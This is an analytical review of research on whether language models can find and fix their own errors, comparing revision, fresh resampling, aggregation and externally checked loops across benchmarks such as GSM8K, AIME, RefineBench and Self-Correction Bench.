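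The experiment also fits the two-state formula well. With limits of one, two and three rounds, accuracy was 73.4%, 78.2% and 79.8%, with gains of 15.0, 4.8 and 1.6 points. Each gain is about a third of the one before, which implies a ceiling of about 80.6%. A limit of four rounds gave 79.6%, no improvement over three.

GPT-4 generated the tasks, and most contain one planted error, which may be easier to find than a natural one. Wu, Liu and Shu also report 41% less "overshoot", meaning corrections that make an answer worse, but they measure this with the system's own error score. The loop ends when the error score stays the same, even if it is high, so the system can stop at an answer it still rates as probably wrong.

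A stopping rule based on a poor check can be worse than none. Liu and colleagues also tried a version of their loop that accepted a solution after it passed the model's own check five times in a row and ended the run after ten failures in a row. This version solved two of the nine hard AIME problems, while the loop that ignored the check's result and kept going solved five. Some runs with the stopping rule ended too early, and others accepted a wrong solution.

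## Can a model find and fix its own errors?

A model can often fix its own errors when an answer is much easier to check than to produce. In most other tests without outside feedback, gains have been close to zero, and some models have got worse. Training can help, partly by teaching a model to leave correct answers unchanged.

To correct its own output, a model has to detect an error and then produce something better, and it can fail at either step.

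### The first negative results

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed that some well-known early gains from self-correction depended on an answer key. The earlier experiments stopped revising an answer as soon as it matched the key, so the model could not change a correct answer to a wrong one. Huang and colleagues ran up to two rounds of review and revision with and without the key. CommonSenseQA is a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. All figures are percentages.

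| Model and dataset | First answer | One round, no key | Two rounds, no key | Up to two rounds, with key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

Even the gains made with the answer key are weak evidence that a model can correct its errors. CommonSenseQA offers five options per question, so guessing at random among the untried options, and stopping when right, would fix half of the wrong answers in two rounds. That would have raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached.

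The losses without the answer key should also be discounted somewhat, because they depend on the model and the review prompt. GPT-3.5 lost almost half its accuracy on CommonSenseQA, and Huang and colleagues suggest that asking for a review pushed it towards other plausible options. They also tried three review prompts on GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-2. With the best prompt, GPT-4 Turbo had one fewer right answer out of 200 on each dataset after two rounds, so reviewing didn't help but did little harm. Llama-2 lost at least 20 points with every prompt.

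Huang and colleagues also checked the sentence-writing task from *Self-Refine*. With the original prompts, the score rose from 53.0 to 61.1 over seven calls to the model, mostly because the loop made up for an unclear instruction. With a clearer first prompt, the model scored 81.8 in one call, and running the loop on that draft lowered the score to 75.1.

Kamoi and colleagues surveyed the research up to May 2024 and found no reliable evidence that prompting a model to criticise itself improves its best first answer on general tasks. They did find good evidence that models can correct their errors when given reliable external feedback, or after fine-tuning on large datasets, often with more than 100,000 examples.

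They allowed one exception, for tasks where checking is unusually easy. For example, a model that lists politicians born in New York can then check each person's birthplace separately. For other tasks, they considered the critique the bottleneck, because models can usually act on reliable feedback but struggle to produce it.

### Does a second look add any information?

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* gives a general argument for why self-correction fails. Call the question X, the right answer Y and the model's first answer A. The model produces A from the question, its fixed weights and some random choices. The random choices have nothing to do with the right answer, so A adds nothing about Y to what the model could already get from X:

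H(Y | X, A) = H(Y | X)

Here H is the remaining uncertainty about Y. The paper concludes that a revision based only on X and A is another attempt at the question, and that there is no reason to expect it to be better than the first.

The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and groups of non-expert human workers in two passes. In the first pass, each answered a question. In the second, each saw the question again with an earlier answer and could keep or change that answer. The first task was to guess a film review's rating from 1 to 10. For MalAlgoQA, they chose which of four explanations matched a given answer to a math problem, and for TISER, they answered questions about the timing of events in a text. The table shows the relative change from the first pass to the second.

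| Task | Human workers, on average | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| Film ratings (squared error) | 17.8% better | 5.1% to 29.2% worse |
| MalAlgoQA (accuracy) | 6.0% better | From 1.8% worse to 0.6% better |
| TISER (accuracy) | 4.7% better | From 3.0% worse to 2.2% better |

The researchers also compared revising an answer with answering again from scratch, ten times each. On MalAlgoQA, four of the five models did about equally well either way, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly worse when revising. This is the best evidence that revision behaved like a fresh attempt. Newer models didn't gain either, with GPT-5-mini losing 0.4 points and GPT-5.2 losing 1.1.

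The film ratings probably exaggerate the difference between people and models. The second prompt described the earlier answer as another annotator's and asked the model to agree or disagree, which invites changes. A neutral prompt that asked the model to change its answer only if it found a specific error reduced the loss but did not remove it. People also had more room to improve. Their average squared error fell from 2.43 to 2.00, which was still higher than the first-attempt error of four of the five models.

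The equation is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow because the equation leaves out the computation needed to get from the question to the answer. The question "What is 7 × 26?" already determines the answer, 182, so H(Y | X) is zero before the model writes anything. A model can still get it wrong for lack of computation, and a second pass provides more. The same argument would also rule out any benefit from thinking before answering, since a model's reasoning comes from the same question and weights.

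A model can miss an error because it lacks the information to detect it or because it doesn't check the information it has. In the flood summary, the model can find the wrong repair cost by comparing the summary with the original report, but only if the report is still in its input. Film ratings are closer to the case where the report is missing, because the text of a review doesn't fully determine the reviewer's score.

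Two results contradict the strict version of the argument. On TISER, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 54.8% when revising and 53.0% when answering from scratch, a statistically significant gain that the paper's text does not mention. The small model that Liu and colleagues ran on AIME problems also improved without outside information.

The paper also reports "negative information gain" on film ratings, but the quantity it formally defines, conditional mutual information, can never be negative. The researchers instead measured accuracy or squared error and converted it to a logarithmic scale. They acknowledge that this conversion adds no evidence beyond the original scores.

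In their more detailed tests, the models changed wrong answers on MalAlgoQA roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, so they clearly detected some errors. Accuracy can still fall. Suppose a model has 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and changes 5% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. It spoils 4 right answers and changes 6 wrong ones. If a third of those 6 changes succeed, it fixes only 2 answers and ends with 78 right.

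To test whether models could fix errors without having to find them first, the researchers told them whether each answer was right or wrong. Picking at random among the other three options would fix 33% of the wrong answers. DeepSeek-R1 fixed 41%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37%, GPT-4o 33%, and Mistral Large and Llama-3.1-405B only 17% each. All five kept at least 97% of their right answers. For the weaker models, this feedback helped mostly by protecting right answers, and even a perfect error detector would have left most of their mistakes uncorrected.

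### When checking is easier than answering

The case for self-correction is strongest where checking an answer takes far less work than finding one. A logical formula with 50 true-or-false variables has about 10¹⁵ possible assignments, but testing one takes a single pass through the formula.

Stav and colleagues found that on this kind of task, a second pass removed about two thirds of the errors on average across five models. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, as it corrected almost three quarters of its wrong answers and made no right answers wrong. If it had answered again from scratch with the same accuracy as before, it would have made about as many right answers wrong as it corrected, so it was very probably checking its work.

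Stav and colleagues did not give the first attempt an equal amount of extra computation, so some of the gain may come from more thinking of any kind. But across the subtasks of BBEH, their set of hard reasoning problems, the average gain from self-correction tended to be larger where two other models rated the answers easier to check (a rank correlation of 0.65). Gains also tended to be larger on subtasks that needed more reasoning (0.54). On subtasks that scored low on both, such as recommending films, a second pass usually made no difference or made the results worse.

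This exception is of limited practical use when an ordinary program can make the same check. Self-correction is more useful when a check is easy for a model but hard to write as a program, such as comparing each claim in the flood summary with the original report.

### Knowing what a good answer needs

Most writing tasks have no such easy check. *RefineBench*, the checklist test by Lee and colleagues, covers 11 domains, including law, the humanities and mathematics. An answer passes only if GPT-4.1 marks every item on the problem's checklist as met. The checklists average about ten items. The models had five turns and could stop earlier.

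Without feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 29.5% to 31.3% and GPT-5 from 27.5% to 29.1%. When the researchers listed the items each answer had failed, Gemini reached 94.7% and GPT-5 reached 79.0%. The models could therefore make most of the required changes when given that list.

Lee and colleagues conclude that models struggle to identify what to fix. Another of their tests suggests a more specific problem. They gave two models the whole checklist during self-refinement, without saying which items the last answer had failed:

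| Help between turns | Llama-3.1-70B, turn 5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, turn 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6% | 31.3% |
| The whole checklist | 48.2% | 75.8% |
| The failed items only | 69.7% | 94.7% |

The checklist alone closed 67% of the gap for Llama and 70% for Gemini. So most of the benefit of feedback came from learning what the answer had to contain, and the rest came from learning which items were missing. The models could find many of their own omissions once they had the checklist.

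This isn't a fair test of self-correction by Kamoi and colleagues' criteria, because the model wrote its first answer without the checklist. With it, the model might have scored much higher on turn 1. Lee and colleagues also generated most of the checklists from reference answers, so some items may reveal part of the solution. The difference between the two conditions therefore measures the value of information about the target more than a model's ability to spot a mistake it could have recognised.

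Extra time can't be the main cause, because the models had up to five turns in both conditions. In another test, the researchers gave feedback on only half of the checklist items, and the models handled those items well but still struggled with the rest.

The models often reviewed their own work superficially. After the first turn, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning became 70% shorter and it searched less for alternatives. In one example, it reviewed its solution, declared it complete and correct, and changed nothing. Most models stopped after three or four turns on average, although even the best passed less than a third of the problems.

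Results also differed by subject, which the averages don't show. In law, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0 without feedback, while GPT-5 improved little there and did better in mathematics and statistics. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their exact scores are a poor guide to how current models perform.

### Errors in the model's own reply

A model may also miss an error because the error appears in its own reply. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by putting the same mistake in two places. In one version, the user asks for 1 + 1 and states that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the model's reply already begins with "The answer is 3", which the model can then continue.

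Tsui defines the *self-correction blind spot* as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

On average, 14 open models without reasoning training recovered from errors less often in their own replies than when the same errors appeared in user messages. The relative drop in the recovery rate, called the blind spot, averaged 64.5%. For example, a model that recovers from 80% of errors in user messages but only 28% in its own replies has a blind spot of 65%. The blind spot appeared with trivial questions as well as multi-step mathematics. Claude Sonnet 4's blind spot was 41.4%.

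Tsui's explanation is that ordinary training data contains polished answers and almost no examples of someone noticing a mistake halfway through. In the usual fine-tuning datasets, the median answer contained none of the words, such as "Wait" or "However", that often introduce a correction. In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the median answers contained 30 and 170 of them.

Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, with no training. With thinking off, Qwen3-32B recovered from 4.5% of errors in its own replies without "Wait" and 79.3% with it. With thinking on, it recovered from 89.4%. Reasoning models in general had little or no blind spot.

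Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples written by reasoning models reduced its blind spot by 76%. Kamoi and colleagues found that earlier work used 100,000 or more examples, though for a broader goal. Tsui also found that two small models' internal activity differed consistently depending on whether an error was in a user message or in their own reply. Shifting the activity towards the pattern for user messages made the models correct more of the errors in their own replies.

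This is strong evidence that a model can know how to correct an error and still fail to do it. But the 64.5% is for errors that the experimenter inserted. When Tsui moved errors that models had really made into the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. That is a lower bound on how many they could have caught, but it suggests that the blind spot explains a minority of natural errors. The blind spot also can't explain the poor results in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, where the prompt attributed the draft to someone else.

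A separate review prompt already avoids part of the problem, because the model receives the draft as input. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) went further by having the model review documents in a new session, without the conversation that had produced them. F1, which combines the share of reported faults that are real with the share of real faults that are reported, was 28.6% in the new session and 24.6% in the original one. The gain is real but small, and the experiment didn't measure the blind spot directly.

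### Reviews that invent faults

*More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026) tested whether a second review finds errors that the first missed. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 programs, technical documents and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. One version stopped after a single review. In another, the reviewer asked questions, a separate session answered them as the author, and a new reviewer read the document along with this exchange. A third added a second review from scratch. The figures below are averages per document and combine both reviews where there were two.

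| | One review | Second review after questions and answers | Second review from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found, out of 5 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| False findings | 5.2 | 8.5 | 9.7 |
| Repeated findings | 1.4 | 3.7 | 5.6 |
| F1 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.26 |

After the questions and answers, the second review added about nine false findings for every new real one. In half of the documents, it added no real findings. In a pilot, some reviewers also began to criticise the author's answers instead of the document.

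Almost half of the planted errors were still there after the first review, so Song's argument that later reviewers invent faults because the real ones have run out can't be the full explanation. More likely, the remaining errors were hard for this model to detect, and it still reported something because it was asked for findings.

The scoring makes the decline look worse than it is. Song counted repeated findings as mistakes, although a reviewer starting from scratch can't know what the first reviewer reported. Without the repeats, the three F1 scores would be roughly 0.41, 0.37 and 0.35. Song also treated any reported fault that wasn't planted as false, even if it was a genuine flaw or a sensible suggestion.

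Finding more real errors may be worth the extra bad suggestions when a person can dismiss the bad ones quickly. They are a bigger problem in an automatic loop, which may act on every finding. Stav and colleagues saw an extreme case in Codenames, a game in which a one-word clue has to point to several target words. During self-correction, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced about 99% of its clues, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

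Needless changes also help explain why later rounds can undo early gains. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (Rahmani, Krishna et al., 2025) tested six models, most of them small, over up to five rounds of self-correction on the same questions in two formats. When the models wrote free-form answers, accuracy rose in the first one or two rounds, then often levelled off or fell as they changed more right answers to wrong ones. With multiple-choice options, they rarely changed right answers to wrong ones but also rarely corrected their mistakes.

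### Training a model to correct itself

Supervised training on pairs of wrong and corrected answers can fail to teach a model to fix its own errors. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that such training made a model almost as good as the paper's own method at repairing a fixed set of faulty programs, but worse than before at correcting programs it had written itself. The training examples probably didn't match the model's own mistakes, a problem that DAgger addresses in imitation learning.

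The paper's method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. The model tries each problem twice, and the reward depends on whether the answers are right, with a bonus when the second attempt improves on the first. On competition mathematics, the trained model's second attempt fixed 14.5% of wrong answers, compared with 9.5% for the original model, and spoiled 1.4% of right answers, compared with 15.8%. The trained model's accuracy rose by 4.4 points from the first attempt to the second.

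These figures imply that about 60% of the trained model's first answers were right. At that rate, changing fewer right answers to wrong ones contributed several times as much to SCoRe's improvement as fixing more wrong ones. The gain was larger on a programming test, at 12.2 points.

*S²R* (2025) first uses supervised training on solutions that include an attempt, a check and a correction. It then strengthens this behaviour with reinforcement learning, rewarding either the final result or the individual steps. The first stage gives the model some checking behaviour to build on, which matters if ordinary training data contains as little of it as Tsui found.

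Mathematical proofs are harder to reward because there is no single final answer to compare with a key. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) addresses this by training a second skill alongside proof writing:

1. A verifier learns to find faults in proofs and score them.
2. A further check, called meta-verification, examines whether the faults it reports really exist. This discourages the verifier from inventing them.
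3. The verifier's score becomes the reward for the model that writes the proofs. That model also earns a reward for assessing its own proof honestly, so it gains less by calling a flawed proof correct.
4. As the proofs improve and become harder to judge, the system spends more computation on checking them. The resulting labels serve as new training data for the verifier.

After training, the model can look for faults in its own proof and repair them before it gives a final version. It does this without outside information because it has already learned the standard for a good proof in training. The system did well on competition mathematics, but that result doesn't show how much repeated revision contributes, since the same training also improves the first proof.

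Newer work also tries to improve the decision to revise. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) studies whether signals available before a revision can show when to attempt one, and whether a learned rule can do better than always or never revising. *VeriLogic* (2026) combines reinforcement learning with up to three repairs, but those repairs depend on external feedback in the form of error messages from a proof checker.

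Reasoning models already do much of this checking while they write their first answer. Reasoning training also seems to help a little in later rounds. On *RefineBench*, a non-reasoning version of Qwen3-30B lost 1.6 points over five turns, while the corresponding reasoning version gained 1.4. But a model that has already caught its easier mistakes has fewer left to fix, which may be why the strongest model in Stav and colleagues' tests gained so little on hard reasoning problems.

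## Is it better to revise an earlier attempt or to start afresh?

Starting afresh is usually better for a short, self-contained problem when the earlier attempt is probably wrong. Revising is usually better when most of the draft is right, when it would take a lot of work to rebuild, or when it contains information missing from the original question. Some of the best results come from doing both, by writing several fresh attempts and then combining them.

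### Why resampling is the right comparison

A model that revises its draft uses more computation than a model that answers once. To show that the revision itself helped, researchers have to compare it with *resampling* that uses the same amount of computation. In resampling, the model answers the original question again without seeing its earlier drafts.

A second attempt can solve many more problems even if the model starts afresh. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving each problem in a set, and a program tests every answer. If the model starts afresh after each failure, it will solve 84% of the problems within two attempts. A repair loop that raises accuracy from 60% to 80% in one round would be worse than that. If 60% is instead an average over problems of very different difficulty, starting afresh would solve fewer than 84%.

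Without tests, one fresh answer is no more accurate on average than the first, so any gain has to come from choosing among several. *Majority voting* picks the most common final answer. With three attempts and only two possible answers, it would raise accuracy from 60% to about 65%. But it only works for short answers that can match exactly, so it can't choose between ten versions of the flood summary.

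On MalAlgoQA, most models did about equally well whether they revised an answer or started again. In other tests, seeing the earlier attempt made the next one worse.

### How a wrong draft affects the next answer

*Contextual Drag* tested 11 reasoning models on eight tasks: four mathematics competitions, science questions (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU-Redux), reasoning about code, and a number puzzle. The three commercial models took only the mathematics tests. For each task, the researchers collected answers from the three best open models and kept only problems with at least two right and two wrong answers. They then gave each model a problem with one or two of the wrong solutions and told it to check each solution step by step, give a verdict, and write a correct solution.

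With wrong drafts in the input, accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 points. These are the results for AIME 2024, in percent:

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8 | 98.8 | 95.0 |
| GPT-5 | 88.8 | 88.1 | 86.3 |
| Nemotron-32B | 83.8 | 67.5 | 63.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0 | 41.3 | 30.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 17.5 | 21.3 |

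Only 10 of the 30 AIME problems qualified, and they were harder than average for these models. Difficulty can't explain the drops, though, because each row compares scores on the same problems. Across all four competitions, one wrong draft changed the three commercial models' scores by between +1.2 and −6.3 points. Current frontier models probably lose little on problems like these, but they may lose more on problems that are hard for them.

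The prompt also contributed a lot to GPT-OSS-20B's collapse. When the researchers removed the instruction to check the draft, the model scored 41.3% instead of 17.5%, recovering about two thirds of the 34-point drop even though the wrong draft was still there. Removing the instruction did not help every model on every task. Nemotron-32B did worse without it on GPQA.

A few weak models improved after seeing a wrong draft. On one competition, a distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 5.1% without a draft, 7.4% with one wrong draft and 9.8% with two. Much stronger models had written those drafts, which probably contained useful steps despite their wrong answers.

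The Game of 24 shows what carries over from one attempt to the next. A player combines four given numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Each expression can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the tips and the operations at the branching points. The *tree edit distance* between two expressions is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and relabellings that turns one tree into the other. For example, (8 − 2) × 3 − 6 makes 12, and changing the last minus to a plus makes 24, so the distance is 1.

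The researchers measured how far solutions written with and without seeing the wrong draft were from that draft. In every model they plotted, solutions written after seeing the draft were closer to it. This held when they removed the sentence allowing the model to reuse sound ideas. As the example shows, closeness isn't a fault in itself, but accuracy on the puzzle also fell sharply, from 78.5% to 43.4% for Qwen3-32B.

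### Telling the model that the draft is wrong

Telling models that the draft was wrong did not solve the problem, which suggests that they weren't simply failing to notice the mistake. The prompt repeatedly called the draft incorrect and told the model not to copy its answer. On AIME 2024, Nemotron-32B recovered to 76.9%, still below the 83.8% it scored with no draft. GPT-OSS-20B stayed at 17.5%, and GPT-OSS-120B scored 25.0%, well below its score without the warning.

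On MMLU-Redux, the main exception, five of six models did better with a wrong draft labelled as wrong than with no draft. The questions are multiple-choice, so the label rules out one option. GPQA is also multiple-choice, yet all six models scored lower with the labelled draft.

The researchers also separately analysed runs in which the model had judged the draft wrong. On AIME 2024, Nemotron-32B scored 93.3% in those runs, above its score with no draft, while GPT-OSS-20B scored only 28.5%. This comparison favours the models because a run that begins with a correct verdict is more likely to end with a correct answer. Even so, detecting the error was not enough for GPT-OSS-20B to solve the problems reliably.

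### How accurate a draft has to be

In real use, some drafts are right, and a right draft helps. GPT-OSS-20B scored 73.1% on AIME 2024 when its input contained a correct solution. From the accuracy after right and wrong drafts, one can work out what share of drafts must be right for revising to match a fresh answer:

| Competition | Fresh answer | After a wrong draft | After a right draft | Share of drafts that must be right |
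|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 51.9% | 17.5% | 73.1% | 62% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.9% | 18.8% | 73.6% | 61% |
| HMMT 2024 | 40.2% | 13.3% | 70.3% | 47% |
| HMMT 2025 | 58.6% | 20.5% | 76.8% | 68% |

In all four cases, the model's own fresh answers are right less often than that, so revising its own drafts should lower accuracy. If these rates stayed constant on the AIME 2024 problems, accuracy under the two-state formula would fall from 52% to 46% after one round and eventually to about 39%. This is a rough estimate because stronger models wrote most of the drafts.

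When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own answers, its accuracy gradually fell, while the accuracy of majority voting over independent answers rose steadily. The researchers chose this model because wrong drafts affected it so badly, so the result doesn't mean that refinement usually fails. The 8-billion-parameter model improved when it revised AIME solutions for up to 80 rounds.

Two remedies clean up the draft before the model uses it. In the first, the model rewrites the draft and then solves the problem with the new version in view. In the second, it writes a general strategy from the question alone, keeps only the steps of the draft that are correct and fit the strategy, and then solves the problem. The final prompt in both omits the instruction to check the draft, so the fair baseline omits it too:

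| Model and task | No draft | Wrong draft | Rewritten draft | Filtered draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-32B, HMMT 2025 | 80.4 | 67.6 | 74.4 | 92.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, HMMT 2025 | 58.6 | 42.3 | 62.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, GPQA | 47.0 | 26.7 | 33.3 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, MMLU-Redux | 70.6 | 23.9 | 30.2 | 39.1 |

Filtering recovered more of the loss than rewriting in most cases, perhaps because the strategy comes from a fresh look at the question. But filtering takes three calls to the model, compared with two for rewriting. Even where either method scored higher than the model did with no draft, a vote among two or three fresh attempts might have done as well.

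The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B to start again after finding an error and to reuse a draft it judged correct. On AIME 2024, its accuracy rose from 17.5% to 40.6% after a wrong draft but fell from 73.1% to 50.6% after a right one, about what the original model scored with no draft. The training seems to have taught it to ignore drafts, whether right or wrong. If drafts were right as often as the original model's fresh answers, the gain and the loss would roughly cancel out on AIME 2024, but the fine-tuned model would score 7 to 14 points lower than the original on the other three competitions.

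### Removing the model's past replies

In a conversation, a milder way to start afresh is to keep the user's messages and drop the model's replies. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 350 real conversations of five to ten rounds, using GPT-5.2 and three smaller models. GPT-5 compared each reply written this way with one written from the full history. In a check of 80 judgments, GPT-5 and one of the researchers agreed on quality in 74.

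Replacing each past reply with a one-sentence summary gave quality comparable to keeping the full history for three of the four models, as did keeping only the latest exchange. Both methods used roughly an eighth of the text. Keeping only the user's messages gave comparable quality for one model, and deleting the whole history did so for none. The standard for "comparable" was loose, allowing a gap of up to 10 points between the confidence intervals of the two win rates.

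So little history was enough partly because 36.4% of the users' later messages were new requests that made sense by themselves. Old replies can also mislead the model. In one conversation, a user asked for code that used a method called UMAP, then asked for t-SNE instead. The model wrote correct t-SNE code without the old code in view, but with it, the model copied over a UMAP setting and introduced a bug.

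A second model flagged problems of this kind in 14.3% of 729 replies by GPT-5.2. Huang, Choshen and colleagues then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and the problem disappeared in all 96 of the flagged cases they retested. They conclude that the content of the earlier replies causes the problem, not the length. This is plausible, but the test could hardly have come out differently, because a mistake can't carry over from a reply that has been removed.

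Math problems that the user reveals piece by piece give more objective evidence. Models recovered some of their lost accuracy when they no longer saw their earlier replies, which supports the idea that premature answers cause much of the loss in such conversations.

Some requests cannot be answered without the model's earlier replies. For example, one user asked for citations, received a list, and then wrote that the second one was not working. On follow-up messages in general, responses generated without the earlier replies won only about 40% of comparisons for Qwen3-4B and 30% for GPT-5.2.

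Huang, Choshen and colleagues also trained a classifier to decide at each turn whether to keep the old replies. It preserved over 99% of full-history performance but still used 87% of the tokens, and it predicted the better option only weakly. One-sentence summaries look like the better choice for now, because they record what the model has already covered without giving it much text to copy.

### Combining several fresh attempts

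A model can also use earlier attempts without depending on any one of them. Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, describe a method that works as follows:

1. The model writes N independent solutions, usually 16.
2. For each new solution, the method draws K of the existing ones at random, usually four, and asks the model to combine them into a better one. It does this N times.
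3. The N new solutions replace the old ones, and step 2 repeats, usually ten times.
4. The method returns one of the final solutions at random.

With N and K both equal to 1, this is ordinary self-refinement. A larger K limits inherited error because the model can check each draft against the others. If 4 of the 16 solutions are right, a model shown one solution at random has a 25% chance of seeing a right one. The chance of seeing at least one right solution rises to 45% with two, 61% with three and 73% with four. Venkatraman and colleagues found that accuracy also showed diminishing returns, with the largest gain from K = 1 to K = 2 and little benefit beyond 3 on most tasks.

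They compared the methods using Qwen3-4B, a small model. SuperGPQA is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, and all figures are percentages:

| Task | One answer | Self-refinement | Majority vote | Recursive aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 43.9 | 53.3 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
| HMMT 2025 | 27.2 | 39.2 | 35.0 | 47.6 |
| Puzzle games | 53.9 | 65.5 | 65.2 | 69.0 |
| SuperGPQA | 41.9 | 43.5 | 48.2 | 47.4 |

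Aggregation beat voting on three of these four tasks with the same number of generated answers, about 160 per problem, though the model had to read more text because each call included four earlier solutions. The comparison with self-refinement is less fair because self-refinement ran for only ten steps. Even so, it beat voting on HMMT and slightly on the puzzle games, with about a sixteenth as many answers. Voting can't help much when the right answer is rarely the most common one, but revision can sometimes reach an answer that few fresh attempts find.

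As rounds of aggregation continue, the solutions become more alike, and accuracy approaches its limit, the share of problems for which at least one solution in the group is correct. On a coding test, that share fell by 6–8% over the rounds, so aggregation sometimes lost every correct solution to a problem. A larger group starts with more correct solutions but takes more rounds to spread them.

Ordinary reinforcement learning can also make a model worse at combining attempts. After training only on fresh problems, Qwen3-4B did worse with aggregation than the untrained version on four of five tasks. When the training also included problems with candidate solutions attached, the model did better than the untrained version on four of five.

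*Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues, 2025; not the Madaan who is first author of *Self-Refine*) proposes a related method, Parallel-Distill-Refine. In each round, the model writes several drafts in parallel and condenses them into a summary of limited length, which notes where the drafts agree, where they contradict each other and what remains unresolved. The next round sees only the question and this summary, so an old mistake can persist only if it gets into each new summary. In another version, the model picks a few of the best drafts instead of writing a summary.

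On AIME 2024, o3-mini scored 76.9% with one long chain of reasoning, 81.5% when it refined a single draft and 86.7% with parallel drafts. This comparison held constant the length of the path to the final answer, which approximates waiting time, but did not count the tokens in discarded drafts. When Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the same total of 442,000 tokens for each method, it scored 90.4% by refining one draft for 17 rounds and 90.6% with the parallel method. The advantage of the parallel method here was speed, because only 172,000 of its tokens had to be generated one after another.

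A summary doesn't block errors if all the drafts it draws on are wrong. When the researchers passed on only wrong drafts, accuracy dropped sharply, and more for o3-mini than for Gemini. Passing on only correct drafts gave higher accuracy than passing on a random selection. How the model condenses the drafts also affects accuracy. On AIME 2025, with the largest thinking budget, o3-mini scored 83.5% with a written summary and 72.1% with randomly chosen drafts.

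### Repairing code or writing it again

For code with tests, Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, compared a repair loop with five independent programs. The loop consisted of a first attempt and up to four repairs, each based on the last program and its error message. On 164 short Python problems, the share solved within five attempts was:

| Model | Repair | Five fresh programs |
|---|---|---|
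| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% |

These differences are small, at most six problems. The repair runs used a temperature of 0 and the fresh programs 0.8, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the old program and its error. But it does show that repair may account for little of a repair loop's gain. Llama 3.3 70B solved 82.9% of the problems on the first attempt, and fresh attempts would probably have produced most of the rise to 93.3% too.

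Arimbur concludes that repair always uses fewer tokens than resampling, for example 112,000 against 231,000 for Llama 3.3 70B. But the repair loop stopped as soon as a program passed, while resampling always produced all five programs. If resampling had also stopped at the first success, it would have needed fewer than 80,000 tokens for this model, assuming its first programs passed as often as the repair loop's. By the same estimate, resampling would have used fewer tokens than repair for all four models.

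The type of error may be a better guide than the average. Repair succeeded about 45% of the time when a program ran but gave the wrong result, and about 77% of the time when the error was an undefined name. Arimbur therefore suggests repairing errors that the error message explains and resampling when the logic is wrong. This seems sensible, but the study did not test combining the two.

### When the draft is worth keeping

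A draft that is mostly right is worth revising, especially if it is long. A fresh answer to a short problem is either right or wrong, but a fresh 20-page report will contain new mistakes where the old one was fine. There is also no simple way to choose between several reports by majority vote. Revising can damage parts that were already right, as it did in the research agents' reports, but limiting the edit to the faulty part should reduce that risk.

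In a data science project, starting afresh can also mean losing hours of computation and results that later steps depend on. If the agent has changed files, it also has to restore them, because clearing its context doesn't undo those changes.

The draft may also contain information that the question doesn't, such as a source the model found or a choice the user approved. It's often enough to keep that information and discard the draft itself. If the flood summary has grown to six chatty bullets by round 8, the user could start a new conversation with the original report, the three requirements and the repair cost in one message. That keeps everything the user has added since the first round and gives the model no faulty draft to copy.

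## What changes when the feedback comes from outside the model?

Outside feedback usually makes another round worthwhile, largely because it stops the model from changing work that is already right. In the best-controlled comparison, one round of revision never lowered accuracy when the model saw the results of running its code, but usually lowered it when the model relied on its own critique. However, a checker catches only the kinds of faults it tests for, and models sometimes fail to fix a fault even after someone has explained it to them.

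### How a checker changes the loop

The clearest cases are tests, compilers and proof checkers. A test runs a program on a known input and compares the output with the right one. A compiler translates a program into a form the computer can run, and rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. A proof checker such as Lean confirms that every step of a mathematical proof, written in a formal language, follows from what came before. With any of these, the loop works like this:

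1. The model writes a draft.
2. The checker examines the draft and returns a pass or a fail.
3. If the draft passes, the loop ends and the draft stays as it is.
4. If the draft fails, the model receives the task, the failed draft and the checker's message, and writes a new draft. The loop returns to step 2.
5. The loop gives up after a set number of attempts.

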